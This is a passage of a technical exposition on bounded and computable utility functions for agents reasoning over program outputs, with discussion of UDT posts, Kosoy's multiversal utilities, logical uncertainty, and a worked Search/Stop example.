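These programs hang if S doesn't halt, so an agent can avoid the problem only by never answering. Computing for longer before it answers doesn't help.

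If all utilities lie between −b and b, and the programs that depend on S have a total weight of w, changing the answer changes the weighted sum of utilities by at most 2bw. This change may be tiny, but whether it matters depends only on whether it alters the ranking.

The formula also implicitly assigns utility 0 to programs that never halt, because it sums only over halting programs. An agent with this utility therefore prefers a program that never halts to one that outputs something of negative value.

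*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, proposes a bounded total of this kind for updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent picks a string x, such as a description of a paperclip, and tries to increase the probability of x under the universal prior. It can influence this probability because some programs that define the prior simulate the agent's world. In our terms, u(x) = 1, and every other output and the default have utility 0. The total is m(x), which an algorithm can approximate from below.

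A commenter on the post doubts that a physical paperclip would carry much weight, because locating its description inside a simulated universe might take more bits than specifying the universe and the string together. Suppose a program that finds the string in our universe is 1000 bits long, and one that prints it directly is 300 bits long. The first then contributes only 2^(−700) times as much as the second. But the agent can't affect the second program, so the agent's ranking of actions still depends on what happens in our universe.

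The post also considers an agent that balances paperclips and staples by minimising |m(x) − m(y)|, where y describes a staple. No utility on individual outputs gives this preference, because raising m(y) by 0.01 is an improvement when m(x) is 0.03 and m(y) is 0.01, but makes things worse when those values are swapped. The agent therefore needs Dai's more general utility, which takes the whole list of programs. The value still lies between 0 and 1, but its estimates can rise or fall.

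### Kosoy's multiversal utilities

Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives an example of a weighted total in which each universe is an infinite sequence of bits. An agent lives in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. The agent wants gliders, patterns of five live cells that travel across the grid. Its utility is the sum, over all times t, of β^t times the number of gliders in the region it can influence, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

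This utility is bounded, even though the region keeps growing. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a region that starts from one cell has at most (2t + 1)² cells after t steps. There can't be more gliders than cells. With β = 0.9, the utility is therefore at most

the sum of 0.9^t · (2t + 1)² over all t ≥ 0 = 7210.

Kosoy extends the utility to other universes by fixing an encoding of grid histories as bit sequences, including histories that break the rules of the Game of Life. The extended utility counts gliders among the cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't. The agent then looks for the Game of Life wherever it occurs, including on a computer in our universe, because a fairly short program can simulate our universe and extract the grid from that computer.

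If the encoding lists earlier cells first, a long enough prefix determines the utility to within any margin, so the utility is computable. But some programs print only a finite sequence, and Kosoy's utility function is defined only on infinite ones. To handle these programs, we need to add one of the treatments of missing probability that Wyeth and Hutter compare: assigning a value to each finite sequence, assuming the worst continuation, or normalising.

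A bounded utility is not always computable from both sides. In the comments, Kosoy suggests giving T years of life a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ), for some constant τ, and an infinite life a utility of 2. While the person is alive, the best upper bound is 2, and the lower bounds only approach 1. The lower bounds never converge to the utility of an infinite life, so an algorithm can approximate this utility function only from above. To approximate its expected value from above, the agent must assign missing probability to the best continuation instead of the worst.

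The discount factor also has less effect than it seems to. Kosoy points out that if one program prints a universe from the beginning, another prints the same universe from step T onwards and is only about K(T) bits longer. For T = 1000, the discount 0.9^T is about 10^(−46), while the extra bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of only about a million, up to a constant factor. The agent therefore cares about step 1000 mainly because it is the first step of another sequence. The total still converges, because the factors 2^(−K(T)) sum to at most 1.

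A commenter asks why only the output should count. A program that starts printing at step T still has to compute the earlier steps. If the agent valued these hidden computations, as Dai's utility on execution histories allows, it would care much less about the part the program prints first.

For a weighted total, only the product of weight and utility affects the agent's choices, as Kosoy and another commenter observe. Dividing a program's weight by 1 + |u| therefore has the same effect as replacing u with u/(1 + |u|), which is bounded. This change of weights alters only how much the agent cares about each program. If the agent's world is instead one unknown program, the change also alters what the agent expects to see, so evidence can count against the new weights.

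One commenter uses this to object to Kosoy's encoding. Changing the encoding can multiply the importance of some universes by a factor of up to about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the change. In ordinary prediction, evidence corrects such a factor after at most about K errors, but no evidence corrects a factor in the utility. Kosoy replies that changing the universal machine has an effect of similar size, and regards the choice of machine as no less arbitrary than the choice of utility function.

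An agent with limited computing power also doesn't know the total. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy therefore takes a second expectation, over the agent's uncertainty about mathematics, and conditions it on the agent's policy. If u lies between −b and b, so does the total, whatever the programs print, and the second expectation converges too. To simplify the problem, Kosoy then treats the contribution from universes where the agent's physical theory fails as a constant. With an unbounded utility, that constant could be infinite, and subtracting it would be meaningless.

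### A finite list of known programs

When the agent has the code of every program it cares about, its uncertainty is purely logical. *Controlling constant programs* notes that the code of a program without parameters determines its output. The agent may still be unable to work out that output, and if the program calls the agent, the agent's choice helps to determine it.

The code can bound the utility directly. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the world is one program that returns the agent's payoff in Newcomb's problem. A box contains $1,000,000 if the agent takes only that box, and is empty otherwise. Taking both boxes adds $1,000. The program calls the agent once to fill the box and once to carry out its choice. Even without noticing that both calls return the same answer, the agent can see that the payoff is $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, so its expected utility is finite.

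Without such a bound, convergence depends on the agent's credences. Suppose a known program prints a whole number n ≥ 1, but the agent doesn't know which number. The table gives the expected utility for three choices of credences, each scaled to sum to 1.

| Credence in output n | u(n) = n, capped at 10 | u(n) = n | u(n) = 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−n) | about 1.998 | 2 | Infinite |
| Proportional to 1/n² | about 2.36 | Infinite | Infinite |
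| Proportional to m(n) | At most 10 | Infinite | Infinite |

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the credences 2^(−n) because, like the speed prior S, they have no computable floor, even though they are computable and give every output a positive probability. If they had one, 1/floor would be at least 2^n for every program that prints n, which would give a computable upper bound on the output of every halting program. As we have seen, no such bound exists.

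An agent with credences 2^(−n) has to be very confident that the program won't print a large number. The agent assigns a credence of about 10^(−301) to an output of 1000, although a short program can print 1000. If the agent doubts its method and shifts a billionth of its credence to m, its expected utility for u(n) = n becomes infinite.

Research on logical uncertainty gives reasons both for and against such confidence. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. Suppose a program prints a digit of π too far along for the agent to compute in time. If no efficient method predicts such digits, the algorithm eventually assigns each possible digit a probability of about 10%. With u(n) = n, the expected utility is about 4.5.

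But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that the probabilities to which such an algorithm converges dominate the universal semimeasure M. This means that, for a sequence of bits that the axioms leave open, the limiting probabilities give every finite beginning at least a fixed positive fraction of its probability under M. If utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, its expected value is therefore infinite.

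An agent may likewise be unable to rule out any output of a single program whose code it knows. Suppose program P searches through all proofs from the agent's own axioms, which include basic arithmetic, and prints a number n as soon as it finds a proof that P doesn't print n. If P ever printed a number n, the axioms would prove both that P prints n and that it doesn't. So if the axioms are consistent, P never halts, and no proof from them rules out any particular output.

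Suppose the agent gives every statement of complexity K that its axioms can't refute a credence of at least a constant times 2^(−K). Its credence that P prints n_k is then at least a constant divided by k². The expected utility is infinite for any computable, unbounded, nonnegative utility, even though P never prints anything.

### A two-program example

An agent can choose Search or Stop. It cares about two programs and adds up the utilities of their outputs:

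- Program P prints 4 if the agent chooses Search and 6 if it chooses Stop.
- If the agent chooses Search, program Q checks the numbers 1, 2, 3, … for some property and prints the first number that has it. If the agent chooses Stop, Q prints 0.

The agent doesn't know whether any number has the property. It assigns credence 1/2 to the search never ending and 2^(−(n+1)) to Q printing n. Let u(n) = n.

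These credences fall fast enough for the expected utility to be finite. The outputs of Q contribute half of 2, so Search has expected utility 4 + 1 + d/2, and Stop has 6. If the credences in the outputs were proportional to m(n), Search would have infinite expected utility for any d. Capping u at 10 would make it finite but wouldn't determine whether Search ranks above Stop. With d = 0, Search would then have an expected utility between 4.5 and 9, depending on how the credence is spread over the outputs.

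With the original credences, the ranking depends on the default. Search is better exactly when d is above 2. Before choosing, the agent can check some numbers itself. If the numbers 1 to 5 don't have the property, the credence that the search never ends rises to 32/33, and the expected output if it does end is 7. Search is now worth

4 + 7/33 + (32/33) · d,

which is about 4.2 for d = 0 and about 7.1 for d = 3. As the agent rules out more numbers, this value tends to 4 + d. After a long unsuccessful search, the default accounts for almost all of the value that Q contributes.

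The agent can compute these expected values from both above and below, because its credences are computable and it can bound the contribution of large outputs. The direction of approximation matters if the agent wants to know which action is in fact better, whatever its credences. If u is capped at 10 and d = 0, the estimate for Search starts at 4 and rises only if the search ends. If Q would print 3 or more, the agent can eventually confirm that Search is better. If the search would never end, Stop is better, but the agent can't establish this by checking. With the same cap and d = 12, the estimate starts at 16 and can only fall, so the agent needs to check only the numbers 1 and 2. If neither has the property, Search is worth at least 7 whether or not Q halts.

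*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* proposes an agent that spends a fixed time looking for proofs that an action guarantees a utility of at least some rational number, then takes the action with the highest proven lower bound. If the axioms are sound, the agent's actual utility is at least that bound.

Suppose this agent has ruled out 1 and 2 but has found neither a number with the property nor a proof that one exists. With d = 0, it can guarantee 4 from Search and 6 from Stop, so it chooses Stop. With d = 12, it can guarantee 7 from Search, so it chooses Search.
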